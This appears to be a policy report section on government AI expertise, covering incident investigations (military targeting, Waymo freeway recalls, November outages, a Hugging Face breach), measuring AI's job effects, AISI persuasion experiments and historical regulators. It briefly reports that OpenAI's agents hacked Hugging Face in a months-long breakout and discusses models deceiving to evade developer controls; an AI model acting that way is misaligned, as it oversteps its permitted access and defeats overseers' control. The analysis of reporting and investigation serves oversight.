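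Meanwhile, the military has acted on its own conclusions. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that US Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence. The added AI could be a good remedy for outdated data, but it could make things worse if the main problem was that people trusted AI too much.

### Waymo's freeway incidents

Waymo paused freeway rides in its driverless taxis after several drove into closed work zones in April and May 2026. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars because their software had repeatedly failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. It later resumed freeway rides.

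Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that three Waymo cars then entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and that another tried the next day to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the DMV's finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide. It also issued two more recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its cars, one for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

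Investigators could establish much more here than in Minab, because they could replay the cars' recordings through the software from before and after the June recall. Three cars making the same mistake in the same place already suggests a shared fault. If each car had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of entering a closure, all three would do so about once in a billion. Investigators most need to learn why the June fix didn't prevent the November incidents. It may have covered only some kinds of closure, or the new failure may have had a different cause.

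Waymo says its cars are involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Even if true, that doesn't prove the cars reliably detect roadworks and emergency vehicles, as the DMV wants. The DMV should say in advance how much proof it needs. Showing that cars enter fewer than 1 in 1,000 closures takes about 3,000 varied closures without a mistake, by the same arithmetic as for clean test trials.

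The DMV could act quickly without an AI institute because Waymo needs its permit. It is less clear how the DMV would judge whether the next fix will work.

### The November outages

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours. People suspected AI. When a reporter asked about it during the grounding, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin replied that "you just cannot rule out anything at this point", according to Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*

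The FAA had an explanation 18 days later. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports that technicians in El Dorado, Arkansas, failed to install a router in October, then returned on 13 November and forced the installation through despite problems caused by a flaw in the fibre optic line. The router then flooded the network with messages, which disrupted radar and communications at 17 control centres. L3Harris, the FAA's contractor, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router.

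Neither explanation involves AI, but who is at fault depends on which is correct. A bad installation is the fault of whoever did the work, while an incompatibility could be the fault of the manufacturer or of whoever chose the equipment. An investigator who worked for neither the FAA nor L3Harris could test both types of router together, on a sound line and on a flawed one. The failed attempt in October was a warning, and a system for investigating near misses might have caught the problem then.

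There is less evidence on the other outages. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Microsoft traced its outage to a defect in a network fix and said AI did not cause it. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed the NSA's outage on patches for flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. AI had helped find those flaws, so it contributed indirectly to the outage even though no AI system failed.

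To rule AI out, investigators list the AI systems that could have changed the network and check what those systems did before the failure. They then show that another cause alone could have produced the failure. This work is useful even when AI turns out not to be the cause. If officials had responded to the rumours by removing AI tools from air traffic control, they would have lost any benefits of the tools and left the faulty router in place.

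### The Hugging Face incident and reporting duties

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The attack also bears on whether alignment is easy, but it is relevant here because of how outsiders found out about it.

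It may have had no legal duty to do so. California, New York and Illinois all require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", which they define identically. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth requires a model to use deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the attack met every part of that definition. They also object that a company may not be able to tell whether a model was deceptive without an investigation, which the report is meant to start.

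| Place | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days, but 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, defined in the same way | "Without undue delay" |
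| California | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| New York | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |

The EU's duty for high-risk systems will have little effect until the rules for those systems start to apply in December 2027, and the AI Act doesn't cover military uses such as Maven. Britain has no comparable law for frontier developers. In September the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the AI minister what reporting requirements existed and whether they were adequate.

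California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, but the public learns little from companies' incident reports. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and even the versions legislators see may leave out trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). The state will publish its own summaries starting in 2027. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen its law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

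Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report unexpected behaviour and security failures even when nobody is hurt, including those involving unreleased models. Broader reporting duties could discourage companies from looking hard for problems, so Arnold and Llerena suggest setting minimum standards for risk assessments and letting companies combine and anonymise some reports. This is a reasonable compromise, provided investigators can demand the details when a report worries them.

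Without that power, the company decides what outsiders see. OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but only the events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The Next Web describes a breakout that began months before the attack, so that week can't have covered all of it. METR thinks independent investigators need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

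### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiries

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already compel companies to hand over evidence. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios.

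The FTC is using its power over unfair and deceptive practices, so it will mainly ask whether a company misled or unfairly harmed consumers. A company could answer that question well and still not know why its model failed. Companies will answer through lawyers because the FTC can penalise them for what it finds. The FTC also usually keeps evidence confidential while an investigation is open. Its inquiries could expose a false safety claim, but they are a poor substitute for a technical investigation.

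### Could lawsuits do the same job?

Lawsuits compensate victims, cost the government little and force companies to produce documents. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot killed Naibel Benavides Leon in Florida after the driver bent down to look for a phone. Tesla said it couldn't find some of the crash data, but an expert for the victims' side recovered it. In August 2025 a jury held Tesla one-third responsible and awarded about $243 million against it.

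The verdict came more than six years after the crash, and Tesla had changed its software many times by then. A lawsuit also requires a victim who can sue. Nobody was hurt when Waymo's cars entered the closure on 5 November, and families in Minab would find it very hard to sue the US military. Many cases end in private settlements from which other companies learn nothing, and the threat of a lawsuit gives engineers a reason not to write down their doubts.

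A government can investigate an AI incident and still allow lawsuits over it. After an air crash in the US, families can sue while the NTSB investigates. AI investigators could work the same way, with their conclusions barred from court and the underlying facts available to both sides.

### Who would investigate without in-house experts?

Companies would investigate most failures themselves, often well, since they know their systems best and customers want the faults fixed. They would also decide what each investigation covered and how much to publish. Independent groups such as METR would help when a company invited them.

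Ordinary agencies would cover more AI incidents than one might expect. The NTSB and state regulators deal with vehicles, medical regulators deal with devices, and the FAA explained its own outage without help from an AI institute. The gaps are in military uses, accidents that involve several companies, and general-purpose models that fail without injuring anyone. A small team of AI specialists could fill some of these gaps by joining existing investigators when needed, but it would be of little use without the power to preserve logs and old models from the first day.

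## Tracking effects on jobs and society

Some of AI's effects are too gradual for anyone to report as an incident. If employers hire slightly fewer graduates each year because AI does the junior work, there is no system failure to investigate. Easy alignment may make these effects larger by speeding up adoption.

A government needs to know how many jobs AI is removing, who would have had them, and whether they will come back. Suppose a retraining programme costs £100 million. It brings £160 million of benefits if AI has removed the jobs for good, but only £60 million if the cause is a downturn, because employers would soon rehire most people anyway. If both causes are equally likely, the programme's expected gain is £10 million. A government that knew the cause would run the programme only if AI was responsible, which raises the expected gain to £30 million. Knowing the cause is therefore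 worth up to £20 million.

### Why the data disagree

AI companies can see what people use their models for. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by the work task they involve, and by whether Claude does the task or helps a person do it. The data are detailed and quick to collect, but they cover only one company's users. They also don't show effects on employment, such as whether bookkeepers are losing their jobs.

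Job advertisements show what employers intend, but not how many people they hire. The Swiss business federation economiesuisse (2026) cites a report that advertisements aimed at young people in Switzerland have fallen by 32% since late 2022, partly because of the economy. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) note in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* that AI can lead employers to post more jobs that they are less serious about filling.

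Official surveys count people in work and aim to represent the whole country, but they are slow and often too small to track one age group in one occupation.

### Measure adoption

The government first finds out who uses AI. It can survey firms or workers, and the results will differ. For example, if 70% of equally sized firms use AI, but only 20% of workers at each of those firms do, a survey of firms will report 70% and a survey of workers 14%.

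Genre and Parpais (2026) surveyed about 7,000 firms for the French central bank between February and April 2026. Of firms with at least 20 employees, 67% used generative AI, counting those that were only experimenting. Of the users, 31% had already seen productivity gains. Asking how intensively firms use AI, as this survey did, is much more informative than asking a yes-or-no question. Ercolao and Caranci (2026), in *Is Canada's Labour Market Mirroring American's AI Impact*, warn that countries are hard to compare because adoption has no standard definition. An adoption measure is unreliable if a small change in the question's wording changes the answer a lot.

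### Define exposure

An occupation's exposure is the extent to which AI could do, or help with, its tasks. Researchers can measure it by having people or a model rate each task, or by counting how often people already use AI for it. Ratings cover every occupation but can go out of date as models improve. An AI company's usage data are more realistic, but they miss tasks that people give to other companies' models.

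DG Trésor, the French treasury, points out that AI can replace workers in highly exposed jobs but can also make them more productive, which may lead firms to hire more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data to separate the two uses. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell most in occupations where people mainly used Claude to automate tasks, and did not fall in the same way where they mainly used it as an aid.

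If a result appears with only one measure of exposure, it is probably fragile. The American result held up with five alternative measures.

### Choose a comparison group

Researchers then need to estimate what would have happened without AI. They can compare occupations more exposed to AI with less exposed ones, young workers with older ones, or firms that use AI with firms that don't. A comparison is suspect if the groups were diverging before AI arrived.

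Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and measured the change in employment between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. Their main finding is that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers, but the same data can produce quite different numbers.

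| Comparison, for workers aged 22 to 25 | Difference |
|---|---|
| All of them, with their own number in November 2022 | −2% |
| Those in the two most exposed groups, with their own number in November 2022 | −11% |
| The two most exposed groups, with the three least exposed | −19% |
| The most exposed group, with the least exposed | −18 points |
| The same, adjusted for how many workers in each occupation have degrees | −9 points |

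The 19% gap comes from dividing 0.89 by 1.10, because employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. More than half of the gap is a fall in exposed jobs, and the rest is growth elsewhere. If AI pushed some young people out of office work and into less exposed jobs, the gap would widen because employment would fall in the first group and rise in the second.

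The size of the effect also depends on the data source. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13 points in the ADP payroll data but only 2 points in the government's American Community Survey, with a confidence interval that included zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, but not on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people in exposed occupations doing better than others. A recent change in how the survey weights its answers may explain some of the disagreement. The payroll data also over-represent large firms and exposed occupations, so the 19% can't be assumed to hold for all young Americans.

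### France and Canada

The Banque de France's *Generative AI*, published in October 2026, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) gives the figures for people aged 21 to 29, a fall of 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed. However, *Generative AI* also found that firms using AI intensively had about as many employees as other firms.

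Both results can be true, because fewer people were also leaving their jobs. Suppose a group of employers has 1,000 young staff, and each year 300 join and 300 leave. If hiring falls by 28.3%, only 215 join. The number of young staff then falls by 85 over the year if 300 still leave, but stays at 1,000 if departures also fall to 215. The French gap of 20.8 points measures hiring and the American 19% measures employment, so their similarity is a coincidence.

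The bank's summary describes a change in hiring, with no discernible fall in the total number of employees, and doesn't attribute all of that change to AI. The French press sometimes left this out. For example, Delacroix (2026), in *L'IA vole 75 000 emplois par an aux jeunes diplômés*, reported that AI "steals" 75,000 jobs a year from young graduates.

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't can mislead, because successful firms may be more likely to adopt it. *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (Aghion, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) found that French firms' employment and sales rose after they adopted AI. Some of that growth may have come at the expense of competitors, but a comparison of firms would still count it as a benefit of AI.

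Official evidence that AI is reducing employment is weaker in Canada. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of how exposed the occupation was to AI. Growth was slower for people aged 15 to 29 than for those aged 30 to 49. A later study by the agency, covered in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, noted that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

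The wide age band may hide an effect. In the American data, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 18 points for people aged 22 to 25 but only 5 for those aged 26 to 30, so a study that combined them would find a gap between those two figures.

The Bank of Canada looked instead at how easily unemployed people find work. The Logic reports that the gap in job-finding rates between the workers least and most exposed to AI grew from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 in 2025, while people lost or left jobs at almost the same rate. Employment can grow even while unemployed people struggle to find work, so this doesn't contradict Statistics Canada. But the bank's comparison starts before the pandemic, so its figure includes changes that happened before ChatGPT existed.

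### Separate AI from other shocks

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and companies that had over-hired during the pandemic were already cutting back. Iscenko and Millet (2026), who work for Google, called the AI explanation for the results in an earlier version of the American study "flawed".

Researchers test a rival explanation by adjusting for it and seeing whether the gap shrinks. In the American study, adjusting for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates left the 18-point gap almost unchanged, though the sensitivity measure dates from before 2020 and may not suit office work. Adjusting for remote work reduced the gap to about 15 points, and adjusting for education halved it. If the pandemic harmed graduates' prospects for reasons unrelated to AI, the smaller gap is the better estimate. But if AI is replacing the kind of knowledge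 that people learn at university, adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. With all three adjustments, the gap is 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval running from a gap of about 19 points to a 3-point gap in the opposite direction.

The size of the fall also depends on the starting date. The most exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to the least exposed early in the pandemic, then lost about 30. By November 2022 they were back where they had started, so the end of the pandemic boom explains the fall up to then, but not the 17 or 18 points lost since.

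Evidence from other countries also suggests that AI only partly explains weak hiring. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) links Sweden's overall fall in job advertisements mainly to a weaker economy, although young people have lost ground in AI-related fields. In Canada, youth unemployment fell from 14.6% in September 2025 to 12.6% in July 2026, according to Business Data Lab (2026). This fall would be surprising if AI were the main cause of youth unemployment, since models kept improving over that period.

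AI has probably made it harder for young people to enter some office jobs, but nobody has shown how much of the decline it caused. None of these studies found widespread job losses. A government has enough evidence to watch entry-level hiring closely, but not enough to base a large retraining programme on the 19% figure.

### Keep the measure the same when updating

The American team updates its figures monthly, which an annual survey can't do, but an update is only useful if the method stays the same. Earlier versions of the study reported declines of 13% and then 16%, using a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm. The 19% figure comes from a simpler calculation, which put the gap at 15% in July 2025. The gap has therefore grown by four points since then, not the six you get by subtracting 13% from 19%. Officials should ask for results from both the old and new methods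 whenever a headline figure changes.

### AISI's persuasion experiments

Tracking whether AI is changing what people believe requires data other than employment records. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025 by Hackenburg and colleagues from AISI and several universities, reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, in which 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues. The researchers measured agreement with each position on a scale from 0 to 100 and compared the people a model had tried to persuade with a control group.

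Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. Filling the conversation with factual claims worked best, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Combining the best methods moved opinions by about 16 points, and nearly 30% of the models' claims were inaccurate.

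These large effects don't depend on misalignment, because the models were doing what the researchers asked. A political party or a government could give the same instructions. Extra training also made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as a leading commercial one, so restricting the largest models wouldn't prevent this.

The main limitation is that the researchers paid people to take part. If a conversation moves opinions by 10 points but only one voter in a hundred agrees to have it, the average effect on the voters approached is 0.1 points. In the conversations that the team followed up, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later, but the experiments measured opinions, not votes.

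### Emotional reliance

There is less evidence on AI companionship. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes a survey of about 2,000 British adults, a third of whom had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year. About 4% did so daily, which would be roughly two million people nationally. The survey doesn't show whether this use is harmful.

In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week trial with 981 people. Those who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. But the researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, not the amount of use, and lonely people may use chatbots more. A better trial would ask a randomly chosen group of heavy users to cut down. A government could reasonably pay for such a trial before considering restrictions.

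### Who should do the work

Most of the work on employment doesn't need an AI institute. Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that the ideal data would cover all workers, be updated frequently, and include ages and occupations. Statistical offices and tax authorities are much closer to having such data than any AI institute is. Central banks already survey firms, and they need to understand employment to set interest rates.

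| Question | Who should lead | What AI specialists add |
|---|---|---|
| Who has a job, and in which occupation? | Statistical office | Nothing |
| Which firms use AI, and how much? | Statistical office or central bank | Advice on the wording of questions |
| Which tasks can the newest models do? | AI institute | Most of the work |
| Did AI cause a change in employment? | Universities, statistical offices and central banks | Up-to-date exposure ratings |
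| Do models change beliefs or habits? | AI institute with universities | Running and modifying the models |

The main exposure ratings in the American study date from GPT-4, which is several generations old. Two or three specialists on loan to a statistical office could update them each year. That would be far cheaper than setting up a second group of labour economists inside an AI institute, and less likely to produce two official figures for the same thing.

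### What companies could disclose

A government could require AI developers to report how much people use their models for each kind of work, by region and industry, using shared definitions. To track emotional reliance, developers could report how many users talk to a chatbot for more than a few hours a day.

Knowing which employers buy AI and how much they spend would be even more useful. Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't compare firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't, because ADP had removed the firms' names. A statistical office could match developers' lists of business customers to payroll records, then publish only totals. Many statistical offices can already require businesses to answer surveys and must by law keep individual answers confidential.

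Privacy is the strongest objection to collecting usage data from AI developers. People tell chatbots about their health and their marriages, so developers should send counts and never conversations. Even counts can reveal too much when a group is small. If a town has three notaries, a reader could infer a lot about each of them from a figure for how they use AI, so the statistical office should withhold such figures. Developers would also worry that customer lists could reach competitors, and small developers would find it expensive to sort the data. A rule that covered only the largest developers would capture most use at a lower total cost, though it would miss open-weight models that firms run themselves.

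Asking employers to report layoffs caused by AI would be less useful, because the American, French and Canadian evidence all points to fewer hires, which a layoff report would miss. Companies may also find it more flattering to blame layoffs on AI rather than on falling sales.

### Who would track these effects without AI experts?

Employment research would continue almost unchanged, because universities, central banks and statistical offices did all the main studies. Anthropic would probably keep publishing its usage data, but it could stop whenever the results became awkward. Ratings of jobs' exposure to AI would become less reliable as models improved, unless universities updated them.

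Persuasion research would suffer more. Universities could run similar experiments, but few could afford nearly 77,000 participants. Companies can test their own models but have little reason to publish a finding that their products are persuasive and inaccurate. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks most closely under its safety framework.

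## How technical agencies for older technologies have fared

Governments still employ people to inspect boilers and aircraft, even though these technologies never had aims of their own. The United States began inspecting steamboats in 1838, and the Coast Guard, which took over the work in the 1940s, still inspects ships. Governments could therefore still employ AI experts a century from now, even if alignment proves easy. But an agency can survive for a long time without being useful, so we should check what these agencies achieved.

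### Steamboat boilers

Boilers on American river steamboats usually exploded at or near a dock. The pumps that fed them water ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did, so the water level fell and the metal overheated. In 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* near Memphis killed about 60 people. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, to investigate. Historians consider this the first federal grant for scientific research.

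Between 1831 and 1836 the institute's team ran careful experiments, which included blowing up boilers in a quarry. The team disproved many people's belief that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen then exploded. It also proved that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure. But few people who worked on the rivers read the results, because the institute published its report only in its journal and in 500 separate copies. In 1849 the patent commissioner published long extracts in a report with a print run of 10,000.

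In 1838, after an explosion on the steamboat *Moselle* killed 151 people, Congress required inspections twice a year but didn't say what inspectors should check. An inspector's only pay for the job was $5 a visit from the boat owner, and many inspections were careless or fraudulent. In 1852 Congress created a federal inspection service that the government paid for. Its inspectors had to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times the boiler's working pressure. They could also order repairs and license engineers.

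Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, compared explosions with the distance that passengers and crew travelled. Averaging their yearly rates gives these figures:

| Years | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1838, before the first law took effect | 3.4 | 29 |
| 1839–1852, under the weak law | 0.9 | 9 |
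| 1853–1860, under the strong law | 0.2 | 3 |

The weak 1838 law probably achieved very little, although it appears to have cut deaths by two-thirds. Steamboats were already becoming safer as builders and engineers improved their methods, and Langlois and colleagues found no effect from the law once they allowed for that trend. The 1852 law did reduce explosions. From 1853 to 1860 there were about 63% fewer per mile than the earlier trend predicted. Given the traffic, that is roughly 80 explosions avoided, or about 800 lives saved at ten deaths per explosion.

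The estimate is rough, because pumps that kept working while a boat was docked came into wide use just before 1852 and may explain part of the fall in explosions. The law's advantage also shrank, from 77% fewer explosions than predicted in 1853 to 42% fewer in 1860, because the trend predicted safer boats every year. An agency's counterfactual value can therefore fall even if its staff work just as well as before.

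Langlois and colleagues suggest that publicly funded research may have done more for safety than the rules did. This is plausible, but they didn't measure the research's effect separately. Government expertise didn't guarantee good decisions. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt 2008) describes how the Treasury introduced a controversial safety device after the 1852 law and steamboat engineers rebelled against it.

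### Toyota and the borrowed engineers

By 2010 a growing number of Toyota drivers were complaining that their cars had sped up on their own, and some people blamed the electronics. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates road safety, borrowed NASA engineers who specialized in software, electronic controls and electromagnetic interference. Auto Remarketing's *NHTSA* reports that nine were helping at the start. NASA's work and a separate study by the National Academy of Sciences would together cost about $3 million, including the price of cars that had allegedly sped up.

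After a ten-month inquiry, the U.S. Department of Transportation announced in February 2011 that NASA had analysed more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's software and found no electronic flaw that could produce dangerous bursts of speed. The only known causes were two mechanical problems, sticking pedals and floor mats that could trap pedals, which NHTSA had identified more than a year earlier. Toyota had recalled nearly eight million vehicles to fix them.

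The borrowed experts therefore mostly confirmed what NHTSA already thought. That was still useful, because the agency might otherwise have felt pressure to order an expensive redesign of electronics that worked.

The inquiry clearly didn't settle the matter. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy whose clients had included law firms suing Toyota, objected that NASA had concentrated on one scenario, in which the throttle opened wide and the brakes seemed not to work, although drivers had reported several others. It also complained that NHTSA made it extremely difficult for outsiders to check how the two agencies had reached their conclusions. NASA had concluded only that electronics were not the "likely cause", but the transport secretary, Ray LaHood, announced that there was "no electronic-based cause". In 2013 an Oklahoma jury held Toyota liable for a fatal crash after a software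 expert testified that faults in the throttle software could have caused it, though a jury can be wrong about software.

A regulator should borrow technical experts if it faces a question that needs them only once a decade. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 a year per expert, nine people cost about $2.6 million for ten months and $31.5 million for ten years. If the regulator had three such questions a year, it would need more than 20 specialists year-round, and borrowing would save nothing.

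A regulator can borrow experts only if another organization employs them. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, could borrow software engineers from NASA because NASA needed them for its spacecraft. The regulator also needs enough knowledge of its own to use what the experts find. According to the National Academies, NHTSA combined NASA's findings with its own analysis of complaints, warranty data and crashes. For AI, this suggests that one central team could lend staff to regulators of cars, medicines or banks, who would supply the knowledge of their own field. This would work in an emergency only if the team could send people within days.

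### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA, which certifies American aircraft, has let manufacturers do some of that work for more than 50 years. Boeing paid about 1,500 of its employees to check, on the FAA's behalf, whether the company's designs met the rules.

The fullest account is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, including only 24 engineers, six of them senior.

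The 737 MAX had new flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. The FAA at first reviewed the MCAS safety documents itself, then delegated that work to Boeing as well. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), an international assessment commissioned by the FAA, FAA engineers would probably have spotted the danger if they had known the details of MCAS. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

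In several cases, Boeing's representatives raised concerns inside the company but didn't tell the FAA, because no rule required them to. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of them said they had experienced "undue pressure". The House committee blamed regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees. It found that senior FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against their own technical experts.

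The US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, until after the first crash. The agency had the legal power to stop the aircraft but lacked people who knew enough to use it.

There are good arguments for delegation. Aviation authorities worldwide use it, and only one passenger died on a US airline between 2010 and 2018. Replacing 1,500 representatives with officials would cost $300 million a year, assuming $200,000 each. But the FAA was supposed to delegate routine work and keep whatever was new or critical to safety, and it needed enough experienced engineers to tell the difference.

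### What changed after the crashes

The 737 MAX was grounded for 20 months. In 2019 the FAA took back the job of approving each new 737 MAX for flight, and in 2022 it did the same for Boeing's 787. In 2020 Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information.

Progress inside the agency was slower. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reports that the inspector general found the FAA still lacked thorough oversight of Boeing's representatives and was short of engineers. In January 2024 a panel came off a 737 MAX in flight. The FAA then capped production at 38 of the jets a month, and the cap had risen to 47 by summer 2026, according to Funk's *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (2026).

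From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA took weekly turns approving finished aircraft. The FAA (2026) announced in July that both had found similar production quality over eight months, and it returned the whole job to Boeing. This was a sensible way to decide how far to trust a company, and AI testers could copy it by repeating a sample of a developer's own tests. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing results, so it may have been more careful than usual. The comparison also covered only the final check on each aircraft, which would not catch a design fault like MCAS because every correctly built aircraft would have it.

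### Drug reviews paid for by drug companies

American companies can't sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. In the late 1980s the median approval took 29 months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)* (2017). The agency had too few reviewers, and its annual budget from Congress limited how many it could hire.

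In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency promised to meet deadlines. The companies had good reason to agree. If a drug would earn a hypothetical $1 million a day, finishing its review a month earlier would be worth about $30 million to its maker.

Reviews became much faster, and the agency now aims to finish most standard ones within ten months of accepting the application. BIO (2026), a trade association for biotechnology companies, credits the fees with largely ending the "drug lag", in which Americans waited longer than people in other countries for new medicines. BIO has an interest in the scheme because its members pay the fees and benefit from fast reviews, but the Congressional Research Service also reports that the scheme is generally considered a success. In 2016 the fees paid for 3,351 full-time staff.

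The FDA's drug review programme now depends on industry fees, which covered 7% of its costs in 1993 and 75% in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). Every five years the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry, and Congress has generally accepted the result unchanged. If Congress doesn't renew the law by 30 September 2027, the FDA will lose its authority to collect the fees.

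Critics worry that reviewers will go easy on the companies that fund them. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although the FDA disputed their data. If they were right, the deadlines may have caused the harm, and taxpayer-funded reviews with the same deadlines might have caused as much. Economists complain instead that strict reviews keep useful drugs from patients.

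Copying the fees for AI would be difficult, because they work only if companies need the agency's approval. Developers give AISI and its American counterpart access voluntarily, and a developer that had to pay for testing could decline it. A levy on all large developers, whether or not they submit a model, would avoid this problem. The levy would be safer still if the legislature set the amount and the developers had no say in the testers' goals.

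### What the useful agencies had in common

| Case | Legal access | Funding | Technical staff | Task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats, 1838 | Yes | Owners paid the inspector | Local appointees with no criteria to apply | Narrow but undefined | No measurable effect |
| Steamboats, 1852 | Yes, with power to order repairs | Government | Federal inspectors with a set test | Narrow | Fewer explosions than the trend predicted |
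| Toyota, 2010–2011 | Yes | Government | Borrowed from NASA | One question | An answer in ten months, which critics disputed |
| 737 MAX, certified in 2017 | Yes | Government | 24 engineers for all of Boeing's airliners | Broad | Missed a fatal design fault |
| Drug reviews since 1992 | Yes, no sale without approval | Mostly industry fees | Thousands of career staff | Narrow | Faster reviews, doubts about independence |

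Every agency in this section had legal access, and none could have done its job if the company had been free to refuse. But access isn't enough, because some of these agencies still failed.

The value of independent funding is harder to judge, because the FAA favoured Boeing despite having public money, while the FDA does fairly well on industry money. The source of the money probably matters less than whether inspectors lose income when they give an unwelcome answer. Steamboat inspectors risked losing their next $5 fee if they failed a boiler, whereas FDA reviewers still get paid when they reject a drug.

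How well an agency does seems to depend most on whether it offers technical careers. An engineer with long experience of flight controls might have asked why MCAS used only one sensor, but the FAA had assigned only two technical staff to each Boeing programme, and some of them were new. An agency keeps experienced engineers if it pays them properly and promotes them without making them managers, but it also has to listen to them.

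A narrow task helps because everyone can see whether the agency has done it. A test can show, for example, whether a boiler holds one and a half times its working pressure. It is much harder to check whether an agency has made sure an aircraft is safe, and the agency can easily end up following the procedure instead of ensuring safety.

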